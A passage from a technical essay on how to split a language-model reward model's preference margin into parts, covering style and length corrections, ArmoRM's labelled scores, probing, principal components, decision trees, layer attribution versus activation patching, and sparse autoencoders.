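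Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to choose training examples for chatbots. With CIRM, the length-controlled win rate of a chatbot based on Llama 3 rose from 37.5 to 41.9 percent when GRM chose the examples, and from 37.8 to 39.5 percent when FsfairX did. But CIRM barely changed how often FsfairX chose the longer response, and slightly increased how often it chose the response with more bold text. The improvement with FsfairX is therefore weak evidence that CIRM removed a preference for style.

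What remains also depends on which neurons are chosen and what values replace their outputs. A neuron that responds to detailed explanations would correlate with length, and CIRM might neutralise it along with neurons that only track length. Shinoda and colleagues also tried replacing the neurons' outputs with zero, or copying one response's values to the other. They chose medians because these worked best on the benchmarks.

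### What a reward model prefers without the prompt

Another approach needs no list of style attributes and measures how much of a margin remains without information about the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of the datasets used to train it. They replaced each prompt with others chosen at random from the same dataset and rescored the original response pairs. The margins stayed centred around their original values. Ordinary training allows this because a model can often separate preferred from rejected responses without using the prompt.

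Mao and colleagues split the margin for a pair of responses into two parts:

margin = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap

The prompt-free gap depends only on the two responses. Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-related gap as the extra preference information gained by specifying the prompt. They define both gaps precisely using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Choices based on the prompt-related gap must share no information with the model's average preference across prompts, and those based on the prompt-free gap must share none with the model's preference beyond that average.

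A useless split can satisfy both conditions, for instance by making one part infinitely positive and the other infinitely negative, so that neither ever varies. Mao and colleagues therefore also require choices based on the prompt-related gap to be as unpredictable as possible. They prove that the best solution makes this part neutral on average for every pair of responses. If m(x) is the margin under prompt x, the prompt-free gap is the number d that satisfies

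average over prompts of 1 / (1 + e^(−(m(x) − d))) = 1/2

A computer can find d by repeatedly halving a range of possible values. If the average at the midpoint is above one half, d is larger than the midpoint, and otherwise it is smaller.

Averaging the model's scores across prompts would be simpler, but a few extreme scores could dominate the result. Mao and colleagues give an example in which one response outscores another by a million points under 0.1 percent of prompts and trails by 1 point under the rest. Its average lead is about 999 points, but their formula gives a prompt-free gap of about −1.

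The average in the formula should weight each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two responses. Researchers can calculate these weights if they have access to the language model that wrote the responses. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly sampled prompts. The fixed weight can change the average considerably. If a margin is 3 under the original prompt and 1 under every other prompt, the average rises from 1 towards 3 as the original prompt's weight increases from 0 towards 1.

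| Weight on the original prompt | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |

When all the weight is on the original prompt, the method treats the whole margin as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues call this estimate pessimistic because no other prompt is available to show that the preference depends on the prompt.

Each part can mix style with quality. A clear, accurate paragraph is better than a garbled one under almost any prompt, so some of the prompt-free gap can reflect quality. The prompt-related gap can contain superficial preferences. For example, one of CIRM's five attributes is how many of a response's words also appear in the prompt, and a reward for repeating those words would disappear when the prompt changed. Random prompts also make most responses irrelevant, and a reward model may have had little training on such mismatches.

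Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training examples. At each step, they train the reward model on pairs with small or negative prompt-free gaps and defer the rest. On data in which 80 percent of the preferred responses were longer, this method averaged 55.8 percent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 50.6 percent for ordinary training. In a second test, they copied some of the pairs, added a request for the longest or shortest possible answer to each copied prompt, and reversed the preference to match the request. Ordinary training on the combined data reached 46.4 percent and their method 51.6 percent, close to the 52.0 percent from training on the original pairs alone. On a standard dataset with a larger model, accuracy rose from 72 to 82 percent.

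### Better rankings without a true split

Defenders of these methods can argue that a correction need not identify quality to be useful. Mao and colleagues say their additive formula may not suit every reward model, so they do not use the prompt-related gap as a score. They also deliberately tested the method where an additive split is wrong, using an artificial reward that multiplied quality by length. Most pairs with a shorter preferred response still received lower prompt-free gaps, so training would have concentrated on those pairs and weakened the preference for length.

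Dubois and colleagues likewise judge their correction by whether it makes AlpacaEval harder to manipulate and closer to human votes. It works by that standard, but agreement with votes can't show that it credits the right amount to length. Two other corrections they tried, averaging the win rates for longer and shorter answers and dividing the win rate by a function of length, also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, to 0.95 and 0.96. Human voters also favour long answers, as LMSYS found, so closer agreement may mean only that the corrected judge's preference for length is nearer to theirs.

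Tasks with known answers allow a more direct test. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had an AI judge compare models' answers on five benchmarks without seeing the correct answers. On four of the five, the resulting rankings had a rank correlation above 0.9 with rankings by accuracy. Controlling for LMSYS's four style features improved this agreement only modestly, if at all, even though both answers were right or both were wrong in almost 58 percent of comparisons. Style control therefore seems to make little difference when ranking models on such tasks. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether this extends to questions without a known answer.

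They also found a superficial cue that carries real information. Some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat themselves, and these models tend to be less accurate. In an experiment on 500 pairs, the judge preferred the first answer 65 percent of the time. Adding repetition to the first answer lowered this to 29 percent, and adding it to the second raised it to 81 percent. The effect appeared when both answers were right or both were wrong, but was too small to distinguish from zero when only one was right. A regression with a single coefficient for repetition would average over the two cases. Removing the cue would discard information about which model is more accurate.

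## Reward models built from labelled scores

Length and style corrections measure one part of a preference and leave the rest undivided. A reward model can instead score each response separately on several named attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty, and add the scores. The margin between two responses then divides exactly into named parts. It is less clear how well the honesty score measures honesty.

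### How ArmoRM computes a score

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM to work this way and described it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Its 19 labels come from eight datasets of rated responses.

| Dataset | Examples | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
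| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | score |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | judge's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | shares UltraFeedback's instruction following |

About 200 people rated the HelpSteer responses, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. The team converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They kept an existing reward model's network unchanged and fitted one linear formula per label to predict the rating from the network's final hidden state. Each example has ratings only for its own dataset's labels, so they skipped the missing ratings in training.

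A small additional network, the gating network, takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The team trained it on pairwise preferences. Safety, for example, should get a large weight when a prompt could elicit a dangerous answer and a small weight when the user wants help with mathematics.

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative can't cancel this out. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

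corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each label has its own λ, chosen so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback responses. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. Collecting the terms gives one coefficient for each original score, so for responses A and B to the same prompt,

margin = sum over labels of coefficient × (A's score − B's score)

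Both responses have the same coefficients, because the coefficients depend only on the prompt. There is therefore no need to choose a reference set, as there was when men and women had separate slopes. Adding a constant to all of a label's scores does not change the decomposition, whereas in a wage regression the choice of omitted category moved amounts between components. Comparing responses to different prompts would bring the reference problem back, because the coefficients would differ.

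ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its network. The labels therefore didn't lower accuracy on that test, but ArmoRM also learned from extra data, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The sum is exact only from the final hidden state onwards. Tracing the score back through the layers is harder than in an ordinary reward model because, as Nadaf points out, ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt, so it has no single reward direction.

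### One margin, two exact lists

Suppose the gating network weights helpfulness at 0.5, correctness at 0.5 and verbosity at 0, and λ is 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.2 for correctness. The coefficient on verbosity is then −(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = −0.3.

| Label | Response A | Response B | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
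| Verbosity | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| Margin | | | | 0.18 |

An analyst could just as well list the corrected scores. A's lead in helpfulness shrinks from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, which contributes 0.02 to the margin. Its lead in correctness shrinks from 0.4 to 0.32, which contributes 0.16. The margin is still 0.18, but helpfulness now accounts for 11 percent of it instead of 56 percent.

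The corrected label roughly measures how helpful an answer is compared with what is usual for answers that wordy. Like *ODIN*'s decorrelation, the correction can remove some real quality along with the length. λ also depends on the UltraFeedback responses, so another collection would give different corrections.

A coefficient alone is a poor guide to how much a label matters, because it depends on the label's scale. If the team had kept HelpSteer's original scale of 0 to 4 for one label and left the coefficients unchanged, that label's contribution would be four times as large. Dividing its coefficient by four would restore the contribution, but would also move the label down any ranking of coefficients.

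Merging similar labels can change which one contributes most to a preference. ArmoRM has one helpfulness label from people and another from GPT-4, and HelpSteer's correctness closely resembles UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept such labels separate because different judges had followed different rubrics. If the two helpfulness labels contributed 0.05 each and honesty 0.08, honesty would be the largest item, but adding the helpfulness labels together would put helpfulness first. Other labels, such as "overall score" and "overall quality", do not name an attribute, so assigning part of a margin to them does not explain the preference.

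RLHFlow, the research group that released ArmoRM, provides code on the model's public page that checks the sum, along with an example with real coefficients for a prompt asking for synonyms for "beautiful". The largest coefficient by magnitude is 0.199, for code complexity, followed by −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. A large coefficient contributes little if the two responses have similar scores on that label. But the code-complexity score was trained only on programming examples, so it is hard to say what it means for a list of synonyms. The gating network is trained to predict preferences correctly, whether or not the labels suit the prompt.

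### Ratings that rise and fall together

Some of the labels overlap because the ratings behind them overlap. In HelpSteer, raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected a new set of 21,362 rated responses, with at least three raters for each instead of one. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how reward models compare responses across prompts, measured how well a single HelpSteer2 rater agrees with the others.

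| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Single-rater reliability, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

Coherence predicted helpfulness less well in the newer data, probably because the responses came from stronger language models and were nearly all coherent. Correctness therefore mattered more.

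*HelpSteer* (2023) interprets its correlations as evidence that correctness and coherence strongly influence how helpful a response seems. The influence could also run the other way, since the same person gave all five ratings and someone who likes a response may rate it higher on everything. Helpfulness and correctness ratings agree with each other more closely than different raters agree on helpfulness, where reliability is only 0.62.

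AI judges' ratings of different qualities are also correlated. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, examines a judge's scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Some prompts are easier than others and some models are better overall, so the developers first removed the average effects of prompt and model. Helpfulness still correlated with the other three scores at 0.64 to 0.75. The developers decided to use helpfulness alone in one stage of training.

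This overlap can help in predicting preferences. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes it in its theory, on the grounds that better responses tend to be better in several ways at once. But overlap makes credit hard to assign. Suppose that in nearly every training pair, the responses differ by the same amount in helpfulness as in correctness. If one response scores 0.2 higher on both, weighting each attribute at 0.5 gives a margin of 0.2, and so does weighting helpfulness at 0.9 and correctness at 0.1. Both weightings fit the preference data almost equally well, yet correctness gets half of the credit under the first and a tenth under the second.

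### Damaging one attribute at a time

One way to test a label is to change the attribute it names and see which scores move. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, did this with a reward model that has five labelled scores: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the tone and context of the prompt. Two AI models rated the responses in 9,400 pairs on each attribute, and the team fitted a linear formula for each attribute to the hidden states of a frozen reward model. The reward is the plain average of the five scores, so each label contributes a fifth of its score difference to the margin. These weights are easy to understand, but the team chose them rather than estimating what people value.

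For the test, a language model edited 200 good responses in five ways, each meant to damage one attribute, and human reviewers checked and corrected the edits. The table gives the average fall in each score.

| Damaged attribute | Accuracy | Compliance | Clarity | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Compliance | 0.332 | 0.633 | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.389 |
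| Clarity | 0.630 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.578 |
| Coverage | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Fidelity | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.105 | 0.174 |

In every row, the score for the damaged attribute fell the most, and it fell in at least 87.5 percent of individual responses. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe the scores as "causally faithful". In a separate check, which also supports the scores, they removed what each score shares with the other four. The remainder still had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.79 with the matching remainder of the AI ratings.

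The other scores also fell a long way, though. In each row, the targeted score accounts for only 25 to 33 percent of the total fall, compared with 20 percent if the five scores did not distinguish between the attributes at all. An analyst who used the labels to explain why an original response beat its less clear version would attribute 25 percent of the margin to clarity and 23 percent to compliance.

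More worryingly, edits that damaged clarity lowered the accuracy, compliance, coverage and fidelity scores by more than the edits aimed at those attributes did. The accuracy score fell by 0.153 when the edit damaged accuracy and by 0.630 when it damaged clarity. The clarity edits may have been more severe, and an unclear answer may really comply less well with a request. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from a flaw in the labels. Whatever the cause, a low accuracy score from this model is weak evidence that a response contains errors.

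The labels also made little difference to the rankings. A single formula trained to predict the average of the five ratings scored 66.4 percent across four benchmarks and both model sizes, compared with 67.0 percent for five separate formulas.

### Looking for attributes in an ordinary reward model

Most reward models have no labelled scores, but their hidden states may still contain information about attributes. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored a short, correct answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a long, wrong one at −0.92. The preference could come from correctness, brevity or both.

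The benchmark MRMBench covers harmlessness and HelpSteer's five attributes. For each one, a simple classifier, called a probe, learns to predict the human label from the frozen reward model's final hidden state. The easy version has two classes per attribute, such as verbose and succinct, and the hard version has three. The best 8-billion-parameter model in the main comparison, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6 percent on the easy version and 67.0 percent on the hard one. No model ranked near the top on all six attributes.

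A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about an attribute, but not that the score depends on it. The reward layer uses one direction in the hidden state, and a probe can use any other. In the mitochondria example, probes might detect both the error and the length, but the source of the 2.15-point margin would still be unclear.

Huo and colleagues propose a second method, inference-time probing, to find which attributes a particular prediction relies on. They cluster the hidden states of labelled examples for each attribute and find the centre of each cluster. If a new response's hidden state lies close to an attribute's centres, they infer that the reward relies heavily on that attribute. For instance, the hidden state of a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb lies close to the harmlessness centres.

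Distance is a doubtful measure of reliance, because a hidden state can move towards or away from a centre in directions that the reward layer ignores, without changing the score. The distances also do not add up to the margin. They do seem useful for spotting unreliable scores. When the team trained a language model and discarded responses that were far from every centre, its win rate was 62.5 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for ordinary training and 54.3 percent when they discarded the same number at random. But this result could arise just because reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar text, so it does not show that the method identifies the right attribute.

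### Directions that have no names

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts without any labels. The team took 550,000 pairs of responses and subtracted the hidden state of each rejected response from that of the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as its own reward model, and the team calls the set Decomposed Reward Models.

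Their smaller network has 2,048 numbers in its hidden state and therefore 2,048 directions. Any linear reward layer on that network is a weighted sum of these directions, so its margin splits exactly into 2,048 amounts, one per direction. To find out what the directions capture, the team tested the first 100 on groups of preference pairs that focus on particular qualities.

| Quality | Ordinary reward layer | Best of 100 directions | Number of best direction |
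|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |

Picking the best of 100 directions inflates these figures, since each group has only a little over 80 pairs. If all 100 directions performed at chance, the best would still score about 64 percent. The result for humour is far above that, but direction 9 also does best on user-friendliness, so "humour" would be a questionable name for it. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so the same direction could reward humour or penalise it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check which attribute each direction represents.

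Principal components are uncorrelated with one another across the pairs used to find them, which also limits the names that could fit them. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so the two can't both be components if the training pairs are similar to that dataset.

The team compared principal components with random directions, using five example pairs per quality to choose weights for 100 directions. With the smaller network, average accuracy was 71.4 percent for the ordinary reward layer, 90.0 percent with principal components and 84.8 percent with random directions. Nearly three-quarters of the gain from principal components therefore came from having many directions to choose from. With a larger network, the better of two kinds of random direction produced about a third of the gain, which is stronger evidence that the principal components capture something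 about preferences.

### Preferences as a series of splits

In a January 2025 post for RLHFlow, Li replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree. The tree uses the differences between two responses' scores on HelpSteer2's five human-rated attributes to predict which response a judge will prefer. Each split divides the pairs by whether the difference in one attribute exceeds a threshold, and later splits can reuse an attribute. Li limited the trees to three levels of splits, which kept them readable without losing much accuracy.

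Li fitted separate trees to the choices of people and of language models on 2,448 pairs. Each language model judged every pair twice, once with the responses in each order, and Li counted only the choices that stayed the same. Of the 34 models, 13 were consistent less than half of the time, and Li dropped those that were consistent less than 20 percent of the time.

The trees for people and for GPT-4o both split first on helpfulness, then correctness, then coherence, while the tree for Llama-3.1-8B split first on verbosity. This difference is informative because verbosity correlates only weakly with helpfulness in these ratings. People's preference for the response they rate as more helpful is less informative, because HelpSteer2 defines helpfulness as how helpful the response is overall, which is already close to a preference.

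Li also built a reward model in this form. A linear layer on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B predicts the five ratings for each response, and a tree turns the differences between two responses' ratings into a preference. It scored 95.4 on RewardBench, compared with 94.3 for the original model. A three-level tree has at most eight leaves, so it can give at most eight different probabilities. Many pairs with different margins in the original model therefore receive the same probability.

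The path through the tree shows which attributes led to each prediction, but it doesn't assign an amount to each one. Overlapping attributes are a problem here too. When one response is better in both helpfulness and correctness, a split on helpfulness may determine the prediction before the tree tests correctness. Splitting on correctness first might predict almost as well and attribute the preference to correctness instead. To rely less on a single tree, Li averaged the importance of each attribute over 100 trees fitted to resampled data. Averaging makes the ranking of attributes more stable, but it can't separate two attributes that nearly always favour the same response.

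## Attributing the gap to layers of the network

An analyst can also divide a margin using the reward model's own computation instead of attribute ratings. Nadaf's library *reward-lens* does this by splitting the score into one amount for each part of each layer. But in what appears to be the only test of these amounts on reward models, they poorly predicted the effect of altering a part.

### A running total

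The library works on reward models built from transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer breaks a text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each of the model's 32 layers then adds to every token's list twice. An attention part adds information from the token itself and earlier ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a calculation on that token's list alone. The list is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

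The reward layer reads the total at the last token. Let e be that token's embedding, and let a₁ and m₁ be the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in layer 1, and so on. The final total h is

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂

The score is w · h + b, where w is the reward layer's list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives the same answer whether one adds the outputs first or treats each separately, so

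score = w · e + w · a₁ + w · m₁ + … + w · a₃₂ + w · m₃₂ + b

Subtracting the rejected response's amounts from the preferred response's gives 65 amounts for the margin: one for the embedding and 64 for the attention parts and MLPs. The constant b cancels, and so does the embedding's amount if both texts end with the same token.

### The final normalisation

These equations leave out a step. Just before the reward layer, the model divides the final total by a measure of its size, s, which depends on all the parts together. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of a language model, holds s fixed at its value for the text in question. Every amount is then divided by the same number, so the sum is exact again.

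However, each response has its own value of s. Suppose the last MLP contributes 6 to each response before this step, and everything else contributes 6 to the preferred response and 4 to the rejected one. Let s be 2 for the preferred response and 4 for the rejected one.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last MLP | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

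The last MLP gets 1.5 points of the margin, although it contributed the same amount to both responses before normalisation. The two values of s play the same role as the different rates at which employers paid men and women for schooling. Separating the effect of s from that of the difference in outputs would again require a reference.

Nadaf leaves the normalisation out of the amounts, although the model applies it when computing the score. In the example, the amounts would add up to 2 instead of 3.5. Nadaf also describes a check that the amounts match the model's reward, but this check would fail unless the calculation included s. ArmoRM's weights on its 19 labelled scores change with the prompt. Nadaf sets w to a plain average over these scores, so the amounts only approximate a split of the actual reward.

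### Where the amounts fall

Nadaf calculated the amounts for 200 pairs each on helpfulness, safety and correctness. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 96 percent of the pairs in each category. The library also adds up the amounts layer by layer to find where the difference between the responses first reaches half of its final value. In Skywork-Reward, this happened about 90 percent of the way through the network in every category. In ArmoRM, it happened between 64 and 78 percent of the way through, with much more variation between pairs.

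The running difference measures only what the reward layer could already read, so it isn't enough to show that Skywork-Reward forms its preferences late. An earlier layer may have detected an error and recorded it in a form that didn't affect the reward layer's output until a late MLP converted it into a lower score. The sum would attribute the lower score to that MLP.

### Swapping activity between responses

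Activation patching tests a part by changing it. A researcher runs the model on both responses and records the output of every part. They then run one response again, replace one part's output with a recorded or artificial value, and let the later layers recompute. The change in the score is that part's patching effect. *reward-lens* offers three versions:

- Noising puts the rejected response's activity into the preferred response, to test whether the high score depends on that part.
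- Denoising puts the preferred response's activity into the rejected one, to test whether that part alone can raise the score.
- Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros.

The versions use different references, and the choice matters whenever the part interacts with the rest of the network. To reuse the four scores from the invented reward model, suppose the score is 6 when the part and the rest of the network both carry the preferred response's activity, 2 when only the rest does, 1 when only the part does, and 0 when neither does. Noising the part lowers the score from 6 to 2, an effect of 4. Denoising it raises the score from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus an interaction, which is 3 here. The three-part wage decomposition has the same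 form.

They measured the noising and denoising effects of all 144 attention heads (the separate units within attention layers) in the language model GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. When the two texts differed only in which names appeared where, the rankings of heads by each effect had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation fell to 0.51 with a larger difference between the texts, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The head with the largest denoising effect in GPT-2 small, 2.58, had a noising effect of only 0.29. Two responses to the same prompt often share few words in the same positions, so large interactions are likely in reward models too.

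Zeroing a part's output replaces it with a value that neither response produced. Suppose a part contributes 5.0 points to the preferred response's score and 4.8 to the rejected one's, and no later part reads its output. Swapping in the output from the rejected response changes the preferred response's score by 0.2 points. Zeroing the output changes that score by 5.0 points, 4.8 of which the two responses had in common. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place swaps and zeroing on a single scale in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* and show that zeroing amounts to a different dose for each pair of texts.

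### The comparison on two reward models

Nadaf took the first pair in each of three categories and ranked all 64 attention parts and MLPs twice, by the size of their amounts in the sum and by the size of their noising effects. The rank correlations were:

| Category | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
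| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Three of the six correlations differ from zero at the 5 percent level, and all three are negative. The two rankings put opposite ends of the network first in Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair:

| Rank | Largest amounts in the sum | Largest noising effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 32: 5.60 | MLP, layer 1: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP, layer 31: 1.90 | MLP, layer 2: 11.53 |
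| 3 | MLP, layer 30: 0.91 | Attention, layer 1: 6.09 |

Skywork-Reward's margins on helpfulness pairs averaged 6.4 points, so swapping the first MLP alone changed the score by almost five times that much. Patching effects therefore need not add up to the margin. A patched run mixes activity from two texts, a combination that may not occur with any real text, and its score can fall well outside the range between the two original scores.

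### Direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues explain how a part's amount in the sum can differ from the effect that patching measures. The amount in the sum is a direct effect, meaning how much the output would change if that part changed and all the others stayed the same. Patching measures the total effect, which also includes how every later part responds.

Suppose an early part adds 0.1 points to a margin, and a later part uses the early part's output to add 5 more, for a total margin of 5.1. Swapping the early part removes all 5.1 points, because the later part loses its input, and swapping the later part removes 5. The two patching effects add up to 10.1, about twice the margin.

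Backups have the opposite effect. Suppose one part adds 3 points, and another adds 3 points only when the first is not working. The first part's amount is then 3, but its patching effect is 0.

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while the very last layers had only direct effects. When they replaced the output of an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

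Some of this apparent repair may come from opposition that was already present, rather than from a response to damage. Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later units that the main signal could reach, 52 opposed it in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition. If a part adds 3 points and a unit opposing it in this way subtracts 1, removing the part lowers the total by only 2.

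Interactions can also involve groups of parts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the 26 heads that earlier research had linked to the naming task, GPT-2's lead for the right name fell by 4.75. Disabling all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68, because the other 118 heads raise the lead when the 26 are working and lower it when they are not. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one part at a time generally can't detect such dependence. But when they tested one pair of connected heads for it directly, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size.

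### A problem with the last MLP

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, arguing that other paths can make up for a late MLP but not for the early layers. That is plausible for most of the network, but not for the last MLP, which has no later layers to compensate for it. Swapping its output at the last token should therefore change the score by roughly its amount in the sum. The normalisation could offset some of the change, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that it offset about 30 percent of an attention head's direct effect on average. Yet Nadaf reports that the late MLPs with the largest amounts had patching effects near zero.

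The way the library lines up the two texts may be responsible. It copies outputs position by position until the shorter text ends. If the rejected response is shorter, the copying stops before the preferred response's last token, which is the only one the reward layer uses. Swapping the last MLP then cannot change the score. In the first layers, the copying replaces each word's activity with that of an unrelated word in the other response, which could explain some of the very large effects there. Such implementation details can decide the result. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two implementations of what should have been the same intervention on attention heads. Their measured effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

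The sample is also very small. Each correlation comes from one pair of responses, partly because patching every part takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for the sum. Nadaf, the author, acknowledges the small sample and advises users of the library to check important claims by patching.

### Tests on other models

Tests on language models have produced mixed results. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compared scores from a linear decomposition with the damage done by cutting a part's connections to later layers, and found rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 across a family of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. These scores estimate how much later parts use a part's output, which a direct effect ignores. The correlations also compare parts of the same layer, so they don't test the contrast between early and late layers that stands out in Skywork-Reward. *Reasoning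 as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested direct effects and found that they closely matched the results of disabling individual heads on its reasoning tasks.

Other studies found weaker agreement with patching. The method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.39 with patching across the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but about 900 of those heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that finds equations to fit data, and found that direct effects picked out many more parts than patching showed to be necessary.

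To save compute, researchers often estimate the effects of patching from the slope of the output, a method called attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the method's errors to how later layers respond to the patch. For one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.097 between the estimated and real effects.

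Direct effects are sometimes a better measure than patching. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used them to look for heads that resolve conflicts between examples in a prompt, because patching would also have flagged heads that only detect the conflicts. Someone asking which part of a reward model finally raised a score might similarly prefer direct effects, but someone planning to disable a part needs to know its total effect.

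### Layers are not reasons

Neither measure gives a reason that a reader would recognise. The last MLP's contribution of 5.60 points does not show whether the preferred response was more accurate or just better formatted. In Skywork-Reward, any two of the four categories (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) shared at least nine of the ten parts with the largest amounts. In ArmoRM, they shared between six and eight.

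Nadaf also tried to connect the score to named qualities. One test compared pairs of responses that differed in one quality, such as how confident they sounded. Skywork-Reward penalised confidence and ArmoRM rewarded it, but this result is based on two pairs, and no quality was tested on more than three.

In another test, Nadaf averaged the differences between the hidden states of texts with and without a quality, then added the resulting direction to a response's hidden state. In Skywork-Reward, the reward rose linearly with the amount added. By default the library adds the direction after the last layer, where a linear reward layer would be expected to produce a nearly straight line whether or not the model uses that quality when it processes a text. The "confidence" direction raised the reward by 0.77 points per unit and the "hedging" direction by 0.71, although the two names are close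 to opposites.

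## Attributing the gap to sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can describe, such as web addresses or apologies, so they seem closer to reasons than layers do. In a reward model, the analyst can assign each feature a signed amount of the margin and measure the remainder. The names are less reliable than the amounts, because people or language models usually attach them after training, and a second autoencoder trained on the same data can produce a different list of features.

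### Training the dictionary

A single number in a reward model's hidden state h can respond to many unrelated things. The autoencoder's encoder converts h into a much longer list of activities, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each activity by that feature's direction d, a list as long as h, and adds the results to a constant list c:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

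Training adjusts both parts so that ĥ resembles h while few features are active. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, give a common version of the quantity to minimize:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets the balance between the two. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and sets all but the K largest activities to zero. Neither version uses rewards or human concepts, so training does not require a feature to match a quality such as honesty.

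### From features to a margin

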